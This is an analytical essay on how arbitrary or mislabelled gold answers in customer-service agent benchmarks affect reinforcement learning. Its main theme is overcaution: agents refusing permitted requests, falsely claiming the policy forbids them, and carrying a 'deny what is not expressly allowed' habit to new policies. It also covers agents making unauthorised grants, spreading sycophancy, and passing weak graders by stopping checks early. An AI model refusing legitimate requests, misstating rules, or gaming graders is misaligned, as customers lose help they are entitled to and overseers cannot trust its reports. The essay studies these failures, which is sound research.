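*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection a mathematical form. Let J be the share of right answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that accepts answers at random has J = 0. A grader that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. In the paper's simplified model of GRPO, any J above zero leads to the same final accuracy as a perfect grader, only more slowly. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it learns to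 give wrong answers. When the researchers trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters to write Python code, its accuracy started falling once J dropped below zero. But real training has to stop, so slower learning can still leave a model less accurate. At J = 0.3, the model ended with a score of 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the kind of error the grader made, compared with 20.8 with an error-free grader.

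Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a Qwen model with eight billion parameters on 374 short programming problems. They randomly reversed the test results for some groups, where a group is all the attempts at one problem. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the score without reversals when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points at 30%. At 20%, though, the plausible range was wider, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so at a 20% reversal rate the average push on the model is still in the right direction, at 60% of its original strength.

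In this experiment, Plesner and colleagues drew the errors afresh every time a problem came up, so a problem graded wrongly once was usually graded correctly the next time. But Martin's gold answer is the same on every pass through the data.

Zhang's experiment is closer, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained models on 250 programming problems for 400 steps, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with roughly a hundred extra tests per problem instead. The stricter tests improved results on new problems by only 0.20 points, and Zhang ruled out a gain of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment had real bugs. This is good evidence that persistent errors can be fairly harmless, at least for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters in a short training run.

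Rahman and colleagues also used consistent errors, replacing the right answer with the model's own most common wrong one in a share of 2,048 problems. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse once about 50% of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are probably rare in Qwen's pretraining data. Llama's training reward hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose, so it was fitting the false answers about as easily as the true ones.

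### The evidence that wrong labels do harm

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work exaggerated this tolerance. They rechecked a well-known set of supposedly wrong math answers and found that 16.4% were right. After removing those, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Five methods designed to make training more robust or stable didn't close the gap when half the labels were wrong.

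The damage a false answer does depends partly on whether the model ever gives that answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "inactive" if the model never produces it and "active" if it sometimes does. They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems. With 90% of the labels wrong, its average over six tests was 36.2 for inactive labels and 21.7 for active ones. The untrained model had scored 24.8, so training on active labels made it worse. Inactive labels also hurt results, which fell from 44.5 to 36.1 as the share of these labels rose from 10% to 50%, because attempts at those problems were wasted. Similarly, a gray-zone case teaches no spurious rule if the model never gives the rewarded answer, but it still wastes training attempts.

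The two camps' results are closer than their titles suggest. With 10% noise, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of about 1.5 points, which other researchers might well describe as tolerance. Cao's seven cases make up 14% of the airline set, so if arbitrary gold answers acted like wrong labels in mathematics, we would expect them to lower an agent's overall accuracy by a point or two.

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar compromise. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a model can learn to exploit are the most dangerous, and persistent errors that it can't exploit do gradual or limited damage. They also warn that the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones,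 while Llama models showed little or no benefit from random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the reason, so for now a Qwen model's improvement despite bad labels is weak evidence that the labels were harmless.

### Cases without a true answer

All of these experiments measure harm as a loss of accuracy on problems that have a right answer. An agent could handle every clear request perfectly and still pay only the late-flight customers who mention a wedding. Its score would not fall, because the late-flight cases have no right answer. Studies that find little loss of accuracy therefore can't rule out that a model has learned a spurious rule.

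Models tolerate wrong labels in mathematics because correct labels on other problems teach methods that lead to the true answer on the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues observed this directly. Early in training, a model improved on mislabelled problems at about the same rate as on correctly labelled ones, and only later fell behind on them. This protection is also missing in a gray zone, where there is no true answer for the clear cases to pull the agent towards. The clear cases may still pull it in some direction, for instance towards refusing if most of them are refusals.

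Rad and colleagues' J shows how a fixed arbitrary answer differs from random grading errors. Calculating J requires a right answer, so in Martin's case we can treat the gold answer as right. The grader accepts every $150 certificate that leaves the booking alone and rejects every refusal, so J is 1, the value for a perfect grader. Because a fixed answer adds no noise to the agent's rewards, the same model of training that predicts tolerance of random errors predicts that the agent will learn this answer at full speed, provided it sometimes produces it.

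The result is different if the agent treats all customers in the same gap alike. If a writer tossed a coin for each customer, paying and refusing would each succeed half the time, so J would be 0 and the agent would drift. It could do better than chance only by memorising individual customers or latching on to a coincidence. If the writer instead habitually paid in 70% of the cases, paying would succeed 70% of the time and refusing 30%, so J would be 0.4 in favour of paying. In Rad and colleagues' model, the agent would then learn a general rule to pay everyone in the gap, including the sort of customer whom the writer would have refused.

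Accepting both answers would not necessarily keep the agent neutral either. Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that when several kinds of answer are equally acceptable, the agent ends up giving only the kind that was most common at the start of training. An agent that began by refusing in 60% of attempts would drift towards always refusing, even though no gold answer required it.

Two of Zhu and Kang's findings are closer to customer service. About 9% of the supposedly wrong answers in their mathematical data belonged to problems whose answer key left out valid solutions, so even in mathematics graders sometimes insist on one of several defensible answers. They also studied turning everyday questions into database queries, where they attribute many labelling mistakes to the ambiguity of ordinary language. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion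 parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original set than on the corrected one. People made these mistakes when reading unclear text, which is also how many arbitrary answers arise. However, Zhu and Kang treated each example as having a correct version that two people could agree on, so their result shows the effect of wrong labels rather than of arbitrary choices among defensible ones.

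The least supported claim in the argument is that an agent learns a feature of gray-zone cases and applies it to new customers. Controlled experiments make this plausible, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that measured how grading errors affect the training of agents that carry out tasks with tools. A researcher could test the claim directly with τ²-bench's two releases, which have opposite gold answers for Martin and Muller. This would involve training two copies of an agent on the same cases, one with the certificates and one without, and then testing both on new customers who complain about a delay and want to keep their flight.

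## Why the result is often an overconfident refusal

An agent that refuses Noah Muller a $50 certificate can be wrong in two ways. The outcome is wrong if the airline wanted customers like Muller to get the certificate. The explanation is wrong if the agent tells Muller that the policy forbids the payment, when the policy leaves the question open. A refusal with this second fault is overconfident, even though the outcome may be defensible. The refusal would not be overconfident if the agent added that the policy doesn't mention customers who keep their booking.

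GPT-5's refusals in the τ²-bench audit did not include such a remark. In one transcript that Cao quotes, GPT-5 told Muller that compensation was "only available when we change or cancel the affected reservation". It was just as definite in the case where it read the cancellation clause both ways. In one attempt it said it was "not able to cancel your current reservation under policy", and in another that cancellation "for a refund is allowed only if" certain conditions held. Each statement sounds like a plain report of a rule, so a customer who heard only one would have no reason to doubt it. All four attempts at this case scored zero because of the bookings, but the grader gave full credit each time for what GPT-5 told the customer.

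The audit doesn't trace this wording to training, and training on the gold answers of the time would have discouraged GPT-5's refusals of Muller and Martin. The evidence that training produces overconfident refusals comes from other experiments, most of them outside customer service.

### Majority labels hide disagreement

A reward model can grade explanations, which a database check can't do. It is a second model, trained on human judgments to score the first model's answers. Typically, people compare two answers to the same request, and the developer stores the majority's choice as the label. If seven out of ten people prefer refusing Muller's request to granting it, the stored label is the same as if all ten had.

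The usual Bradley–Terry reward model gives each answer a score r and estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the developer trains on all ten votes, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer trains on only the majority label, the target probability is 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

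In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how often this matters, using the individual votes behind two sets of comparisons, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. They attribute most of the disagreement to differences in taste or unclear requests, and only a minority to mistakes.

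They then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to its preferred answer.

| Training data | Pairs where annotators agreed | Diverging pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.786 | 0.798 |
| MultiPref, every vote | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| HelpSteer2, every vote | 0.718 | 0.678 |

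The models were about as decisive when people disagreed as when they agreed. Keeping every vote made the models less confident overall, but the drop was barely larger on pairs where people disagreed than on pairs where they agreed, so discarded votes are only part of the problem. A model that gives each answer a single score also can't separately represent disagreement about that answer.

The researchers therefore built a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. They trained it to match the whole spread of votes, including ties and slight preferences. They measured how well it identified diverging pairs by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the standard model trained on majority labels, and it predicted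 which answer people preferred just as well. A variant that predicts the full distribution of ratings scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2. This is an improvement, but such a model would still misjudge many cases.

Later work has mostly extended this result rather than repeated it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a different kind of distributional model predicts several peaks more often when annotators are more divided, though the paper used the same HelpSteer2 votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of votes for each answer and adds two more datasets. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that reward models trained on combined labels can't distinguish unanimous cases from evenly split ones.

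A gold answer written by one person contains even less information than a majority label, because nobody records whether a second writer would have agreed. A reward model built from such answers could score a flat refusal as highly for Muller as for a regular member in economy, whom the policy plainly excludes.

This explains false certainty better than it explains refusal. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models as judges, a common substitute for human annotators. In disputed comparisons between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. Between two refusals, it usually preferred the one without a blunt statement of inability. It also scored clarifying questions lower than answers that covered several interpretations (6.94 against 8.48 out of 10). An agent trained to score well with this judge would probably learn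 to sound confident, but not to refuse more often.

### Vague instructions leave annotators to their habits

Annotators can also agree for a reason the developer never intended. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which people ranked answers to users who had written about self-harm. Some favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. A model trained on those rankings could learn a spurious rule from this sensible habit and give every user the US number.

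According to the researchers, annotators with incomplete instructions may have to rely on personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. They don't say how many annotators were involved, so the hotline example only illustrates the problem. Their model trained on human feedback scored 91.7 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 95.8 for a model trained only to be helpful and 97.1 for one trained with detailed written rules. The model trained with written rules was about as safe as the human-feedback model and made far fewer unnecessary refusals. But these two models differed in training method as well as instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the overcaution came from vague instructions.

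Whether habit leads to refusal in customer service depends on who writes the cases. A writer who has worked under a strict supervisor might refuse whenever the handbook doesn't cover a case, since a supervisor is more likely to notice an unauthorised payment than to notice a customer who went without one and didn't complain. The original author of Muller's and Martin's cases had the opposite habit. In the June 2025 release, the gold answers withheld what the customer wanted in three of Cao's seven disputed cases, and this rose to five after the corrections of March 2026.

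### Refusals attach to harmless details

The best evidence that models learn to refuse too much comes from safety training, in which developers teach a model to turn down dangerous requests. The training examples pair requests with refusals but don't mark which words made a request dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. The model may learn to associate refusal with fakery, but also with "create a video" or "can you help me". The paper calls these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

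To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet legally. Before the new training, a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.63% of these harmless versions. After training on only the harmful requests and their refusals, it refused all of the harmless versions. When ordinary requests with helpful answers made up 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71.37%. The rate fell as the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the originals, reaching 45.38% for the loosest paraphrases.

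General examples of helpfulness gave little protection, but closely matched ones worked much better. With about 22,000 ordinary requests in the mix, the model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers replaced those requests with 248 harmless remainders paired with helpful answers, it refused 0.99%. (They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a crude method.)

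An airline's clear cases would supply some matched examples, because eligible customers who change a delayed booking do get certificates. But those customers differ from Muller on the disputed point, because Muller kept the booking. If the gold answers refuse everyone who keeps their booking, the cases where customers got certificates make the agent more likely to treat keeping the booking as the reason for refusing.

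In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how refusals spread during training by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 toxic ones paired with refusals. Fewer than 5% of the examples were refusals, but the trained models refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic, such as "How to kill a python process". In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, though this result comes from a single prompt.

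They explain this with gradients, the directions in which training on a given request would adjust the model's parameters. When the model learns to refuse one request, the probability that it refuses another changes roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two requests' gradients. The researchers compared sets of 25 prompts and found that this similarity was high between toxic and toxic-looking requests throughout training. By the same reasoning, learning to refuse a regular member who complains about a delay should make the model more likely to refuse Muller, who makes the same complaint in much the same words.

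The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. They trained models on 256 of these refusals, edited in different ways, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. The table shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model then answered.

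| What the training refusals contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 49% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 56% |
| Reasons, then stock phrase | 60% | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 75% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 83% |

The models trained on specific reasons complied with 4% to 8% of harmful requests, compared with at most 2% for those trained on the stock phrase followed by reasons. This increase was small compared with the gain in harmless requests answered. Kim and Kim conclude that opening with a stock phrase leads models to rely on superficial cues.

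The sentence "Compensation is only available if you change or cancel" could play the same role in a customer-service dataset. If every refused delay complaint contains it, training does little to teach the agent which fact about the customer decided the case. But none of these three studies trained an agent on a company's policy, and they measured whether models refused requests they should have answered, not whether an otherwise defensible refusal overstated the rule.

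### What an agent earns by doing nothing

An agent that never calls a tool leaves the database unchanged, so it passes every case whose gold answer is an unchanged database, unless the grader also requires some particular text. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the original τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline cases (19 out of 50) and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

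Some more capable models have also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 30% and OpenAI's o3 at 20% on the same 50 cases, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached 44%. Doing nothing works poorly in retail, where Zhu and colleagues' empty agent passed 6% of the cases and an empty run in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) passed 5 of 115.

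Training often teaches an agent to refuse because a refusal is easy to get right, while a grant has to match the gold answer in every detail. A high score for doing nothing wouldn't have this effect by itself, because an agent that does nothing fails the other 31 airline cases, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards any attempt that succeeds.

For requests that fall in a gap in the policy, let g be the share of gold answers that grant the request, and let e be the chance that an agent that decides to grant it gets every detail right. If the agent treats all customers in the gap alike, its average reward is 1 − g for refusing and g × e for granting. Granting therefore has the higher average reward only if g is greater than 1/(1 + e). This threshold is 50% if the agent always gets the details right (e = 1) and 62.5% if e = 0.6.

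In Cao's runs, agents issued a certificate to Muller or Martin four times and matched the gold answer once. Four attempts are very few, but taken at face value they give e = 0.25 and a threshold of 80%. If a case writer paid 70% of such customers, the agent would then learn to refuse all of them instead of paying them all. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this bias toward refusal but doesn't remove it. The bias also shrinks as the agent gets better at issuing certificates correctly, so it should be strongest early in training.

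The grader doesn't correct false certainty either. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release of τ²-bench still grades airline cases by the database and any required output. A language model also checks statements about the conversation, but only in 40 retail cases. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) proposes auditing an agent's actions and its statements about the policy separately, which would catch a correct refusal that misquotes a rule.

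*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes 175 cases in which the agent should change nothing, but passes only if it first looks up the facts that justify this. Across ten combinations of model and software, agents stopped before finishing those checks in 21.7% to 62.9% of runs. The agent with the highest rate, built on the model GLM-5.2, passed 34.3% of its runs. A grader that looked only at the final state would presumably also have passed the runs that stopped too early, raising this agent's pass rate to about 97%.

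### Arbitrary answers can also teach agents to grant too much

Agents can learn to grant requests overconfidently in the same way. An agent trained on mostly permissive gold answers may tell customers that they are "entitled" to a certificate that the policy never promised. Majority labels hide disagreement about grants just as they hide disagreement about refusals, and an agent can also learn to treat harmless details as reasons to grant a request.

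Agents on τ²-bench do make this error. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, counted how often agents changed the database when the gold answer expected no change. Without extra safeguards, this happened in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. Human annotators confirmed 11 such errors in a sample, and a language model judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was shown. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy text, the stronger judge rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the correct runs. A developer who used the weaker judge to assign reward would reinforce unauthorised grants.

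The reward can also make an agent too willing to answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* tested agents on questions their search tool could not answer, and had the tool explicitly refuse.

This 2026 paper reports that Search-R1, an agent never rewarded in training for answering "unknown", declined to answer in under 1% of runs and gave a wrong answer in 94%. Three other agents declined 83.7% of the time on average.

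A wrong refusal can also cost less than a wrong grant. An airline can issue a certificate tomorrow that it withheld today, but it can't easily take one back, and a cancelled booking may be impossible to restore at the same price. Suppose the operator would approve Muller's request with probability a. Refusing has the lower expected cost if (1 − a) times the cost of a wrong grant is greater than a times the cost of a wrong refusal. If approval is as likely as not, and a wrong grant costs $50 while a wrong refusal costs perhaps $20 in lost goodwill, the agent should refuse.

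That calculation supports refusing, but not claiming that the policy requires the refusal. The agent would save the same $50 by admitting that the policy is unclear, and Muller would still have a reason to ask a human. Saying that compensation is "only available" with a change or cancellation removes that reason and gives a customer who was happy with the late flight an incentive to change it.

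## Whether such rules carry over to unseen policies

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the airline's cases and a shop then deploys it. The shop's policy is unseen, meaning it did not appear in the agent's training. The agent can follow whatever the policy states clearly. When the policy doesn't cover a case, a new employee could ask a supervisor how the shop usually handles such things. Cao points out that agents lack this access, so an agent has to fill the gap with habits from training.

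### Three forms of transfer

If an agent was trained to refuse a delay certificate to every customer who, like Noah Muller, wanted to keep the booking, and it now does so reliably, it could have learned any of at least three rules, which differ in how broadly they apply.

The agent may have tied the refusal to the clause itself, so that the same clause in another company's policy triggers it again. A furniture shop might copy the airline's text almost word for word. Its policy would then say that a member who complains about a late delivery and wants to change or cancel the order may get a $50 certificate, after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the order. If a member whose sofa is a week late asked for compensation but wanted to keep the order, the agent would refuse, even if the shop meant the clause to cover such customers.

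The agent may instead have learned a rule about a type of clause, which it then applies to similar clauses in different words. A lighting shop's policy might read, "Once a return has been processed, we can add a $10 credit for the inconvenience." A customer with a scratched lamp would like the credit but wants to keep the lamp. The clause shares none of the airline's wording, but it too mentions a benefit together with a step the customer doesn't want. An agent that had learned to treat every such step as a condition would refuse the credit.

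The broadest rule an agent can learn is a general disposition, such as denying whatever a policy does not expressly allow. For example, a bookshop customer might ask the agent to deliver a parcel a week later because of a holiday. The software can change the date, and the policy doesn't mention date changes. An agent with this disposition would refuse, and might add that the policy forbids the change. An agent could have learned the opposite disposition, to grant whatever a policy does not forbid, from Muller's original gold answer, the $50 certificate.

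A disposition can affect the agent's answer wherever a policy has a gap, whereas the furniture shop's problem arises only where companies share wording, for example because they started from the same template. Training is also unlikely to remove a disposition by accident, because only gray-zone cases with the opposite gold answer would penalise it. Clear cases don't test it, so adding more of them, even from ten more companies, would have no such effect.

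A shop's software can stop an agent from granting some requests it should not. The retail tools in τ²-bench, for example, reject a second modification of an order however the agent reads the policy. But these checks run only when the agent calls a tool, so they would not catch a habit of refusing.

### What identical answers can teach

*Model Spec Midtraining*, an experiment by Li, Wichers and colleagues that Anthropic published in May 2026, shows that the same answers can teach two models different lessons. The researchers started with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained only to predict text, and wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both specifications contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained these preferences by a liking for affordable, easily available things, and the other by a liking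 for things associated with American culture.

Each copy first trained on synthetic documents discussing its own specification. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences. The researchers then asked them about subjects the conversations had not covered. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds. Models that had trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly. The conversations therefore contributed to the result, but the documents determined which value the conversations strengthened.

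When several rules fit a set of answers equally well, the answers don't determine which rule the model learns, but its earlier training can. A developer can't tell from the agent's refusals of Muller and similar customers whether it will also refuse the sofa buyer, the lamp buyer or the customer on holiday. Two developers who train different models on the same cases may get agents that behave alike at the airline but differently at the bookshop.

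The experiment differs greatly from customer service, though. The researchers wrote the documents for this purpose, and the documents explained the same preferences that the conversations later displayed. An airline agent's training presumably included no essay explaining why Muller got nothing. Its earlier training probably included plenty of text about officials and support staff who won't do anything that isn't in the handbook, but how strongly such text would affect its behavior is unknown.

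Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, because a reward can't distinguish between rules that earn it equally often. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately simple example. The researchers first trained Google's Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. The questions were labeled A or B and were otherwise identical. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After this training, the model played each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers under label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, but under label B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice, who refuses those questions.

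No reward ever applied to label B, and the model could still answer. The researchers stress that the construction is artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They put the refusals into Alice themselves, so the result shows only that a reward in one setting can produce refusals in another if the same habit causes the behavior in both.

Their mathematics applies more directly to gaps in a policy. In the idealised version, a model follows one of several fixed rules on each attempt. Rule i has a share wᵢ of the attempts and earns an average reward rᵢ, and the average over all attempts is R. The share is proportional to e raised to a score ηᵢ, and training changes that score at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). For two rules that earn the same reward r, the logarithm of w₁/w₂ therefore changes at the rate

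(w₁ − w₂)(r − R).

As long as some worse rule remains in use, the two refusing rules' reward r is greater than the average reward R, so the one that was more common at the start increases its lead. In an invented example, the airline agent follows the rule "a certificate requires a change of booking" in 30% of attempts, follows "deny whatever is not expressly allowed" in 10%, and pays in 60%. If every gold answer is a refusal, both refusing rules earn 1 and paying earns 0. R is therefore 0.4, and the narrow rule's lead over the broad one grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, although both are perfect on the training cases. If their starting shares were reversed, the broad rule would lead instead, and a developer would see the same training scores.

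### A reward that spread beyond its instructions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a commercial example. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. During reinforcement learning, a reward meant to encourage that style also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without those words.

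The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. But OpenAI found that, over the course of training, the rate of goblin and gremlin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward had never applied without them. As a hypothetical example, if the rate rose from 8 to 16 mentions per thousand responses with the personality, it would rise from about 0.1 to 0.2 without it.

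Later training can carry such a habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs that mention the creatures are reused for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to mention them again. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the data. Developers of customer-service agents also reuse conversations generated by other models, so one model's habit in gray-zone cases could enter another's training in the same way.

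The case is relevant because the model receives a personality and an operator policy in the same way, as standing instructions that precede the conversation. If a reward given under one personality can change behaviour under the others, a reward given under the airline's policy might change behaviour under the bookshop's. However, the evidence comes from one product's history, without a second model trained identically except for the faulty reward, and OpenAI writes only that it "suggests" transfer. Using a figure of speech also doesn't reduce the model's reward in most conversations. Refusing doesn't reduce it where the policy has a gap, but does wherever a clause clearly grants the request.

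*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, raises a broader version of the same worry. It says that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. A model trained on this rule might conclude that it is an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person".

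The argument about emotional topics also fits an overconfident refusal over a late flight rather well. An agent that learns to turn Muller away because paying might be a mistake could come to put avoiding blame first, and then refuse the bookshop's customer for the same reason. But Askell and colleagues call the argument their "present understanding" and report no experiment for it. The people who train Claude have more experience with such effects than most, which is a reason to take the claim seriously, though outsiders can't check it.

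### How far slants and habits spread

In controlled experiments, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*) used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers that were individually defensible but leaned the same way. One set held 50 answers to workplace questions about hiring, performance reviews and conflicts, written in the style of a consultant who presents individual complaints as structural problems. After training on it, the model's answers shifted left politically on subjects the set never mentioned. The average shift was about 90% as large as the shift from 200 openly left-leaning answers on economics. Two other sets, one leaning left and one right, each held 62 answers to practical business and finance questions. They produced shifts 78% and 73% as large as those from the corresponding economics sets. The model's opinions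 on neutral matters such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed.

This is the closest parallel to a set of gold answers in which nearly all gray-zone requests are refused and each refusal can be defended. A reviewer who approved the 50 workplace answers one by one would have found little to object to.

Two results weaken the parallel. When Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one still differed significantly in only two of ten subject areas. Gray-zone cases make up a much smaller share of the airline's set than the economics answers did of that mix. When the researchers repeated the economics training on Google's Gemma 3 12B, the right-leaning shift was about a fifth as large as in GPT-4.1, and the left-leaning shift was about half as large. They also measured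 opinions, which are easier to change than decisions about refunds.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how far a habit spreads once a model has it. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers from one field that all showed either unsafe advice or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily). They then counted how often the habit appeared in other fields.

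To compare the two rates, they converted each percentage into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes 1. In these units the results fell close to a straight line:

z(new field) = α + β × z(training field).

With invented values of −1 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions would give it on 31% of questions in the new field. The researchers found that, for a given pair of fields, roughly the same line fit different models. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

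Sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects. A model that flattered users in most of its answers on law did so about as often in finance, security and sports. Unsafe advice spread less. Training a model for less time, or with a lower learning rate, mostly reduced the habit in other subjects by also reducing it in the subject it was trained on. Training only the last three layers of the network reduced the spread of unsafe advice but did not affect the spread of sycophancy.

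A disposition to deny whatever is not expressly allowed would presumably have to be measured separately, and nobody has done so. Sycophancy seems closer to the opposite disposition, since an agent that grants every request the policy leaves open is also telling customers what they want to hear. But every training answer in these experiments displayed the habit being studied, whereas an airline agent's training consists mostly of clear cases.

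### Skills often transfer weakly

The evidence so far is mainly about the style, opinions or advice of chat models. Agents that use tools to work through long tasks often carry over surprisingly little of what they learn in one setting to the next.

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* comes closest to testing agents on unseen customer-service policies. The researchers trained agents with reinforcement learning on airline and retail cases only, then tested them on telecom and bank cases as well. In the telecom cases, customers carry out some steps on their own phones. In the bank cases, the agent has to find the relevant rules in an unstructured collection of documents. The table gives the share of cases solved before and after training with the ordinary reward for the final outcome.

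| Test cases | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench), a trained industry | 24.0% → 32.0% | 30.0% → 34.0% |
| Telecom (τ²-bench), unseen | 2.6% → 30.7% | 1.8% → 26.3% |
| Telecom (τ³-bench), unseen | 28.9% → 29.8% | 16.7% → 50.6% |
| Bank (τ³-bench), unseen | 3.1% → 3.4% | 4.1% → 3.8% |

Transfer ranged from very large to none, and the smaller model's two telecom results were inconsistent. That model's starting score of 2.6% was so low that it may have been failing at something basic, which training on any customer-service cases would have fixed. Transfer also depended on the training method. After practising on the same airline and retail cases, the larger model solved 83.6% of the τ²-bench telecom cases when the researchers also rewarded it for favourable reactions from the simulated customer, and 26.3% when they didn't.

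Other studies of customer service found smaller effects. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to handle tool failures in retail cases by retrying, switching tools or escalating. With failures switched on, its success rate rose by 6.3 percentage points on new retail cases and 2.7 on airline cases, while any gain on telecom cases was within the noise. Recovering from errors is partly a habit, yet most of the improvement was in retail. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports a better result between two similar settings, with training in a simulated company's customer support improving performance on τ²-bench's retail cases by 7.4%.

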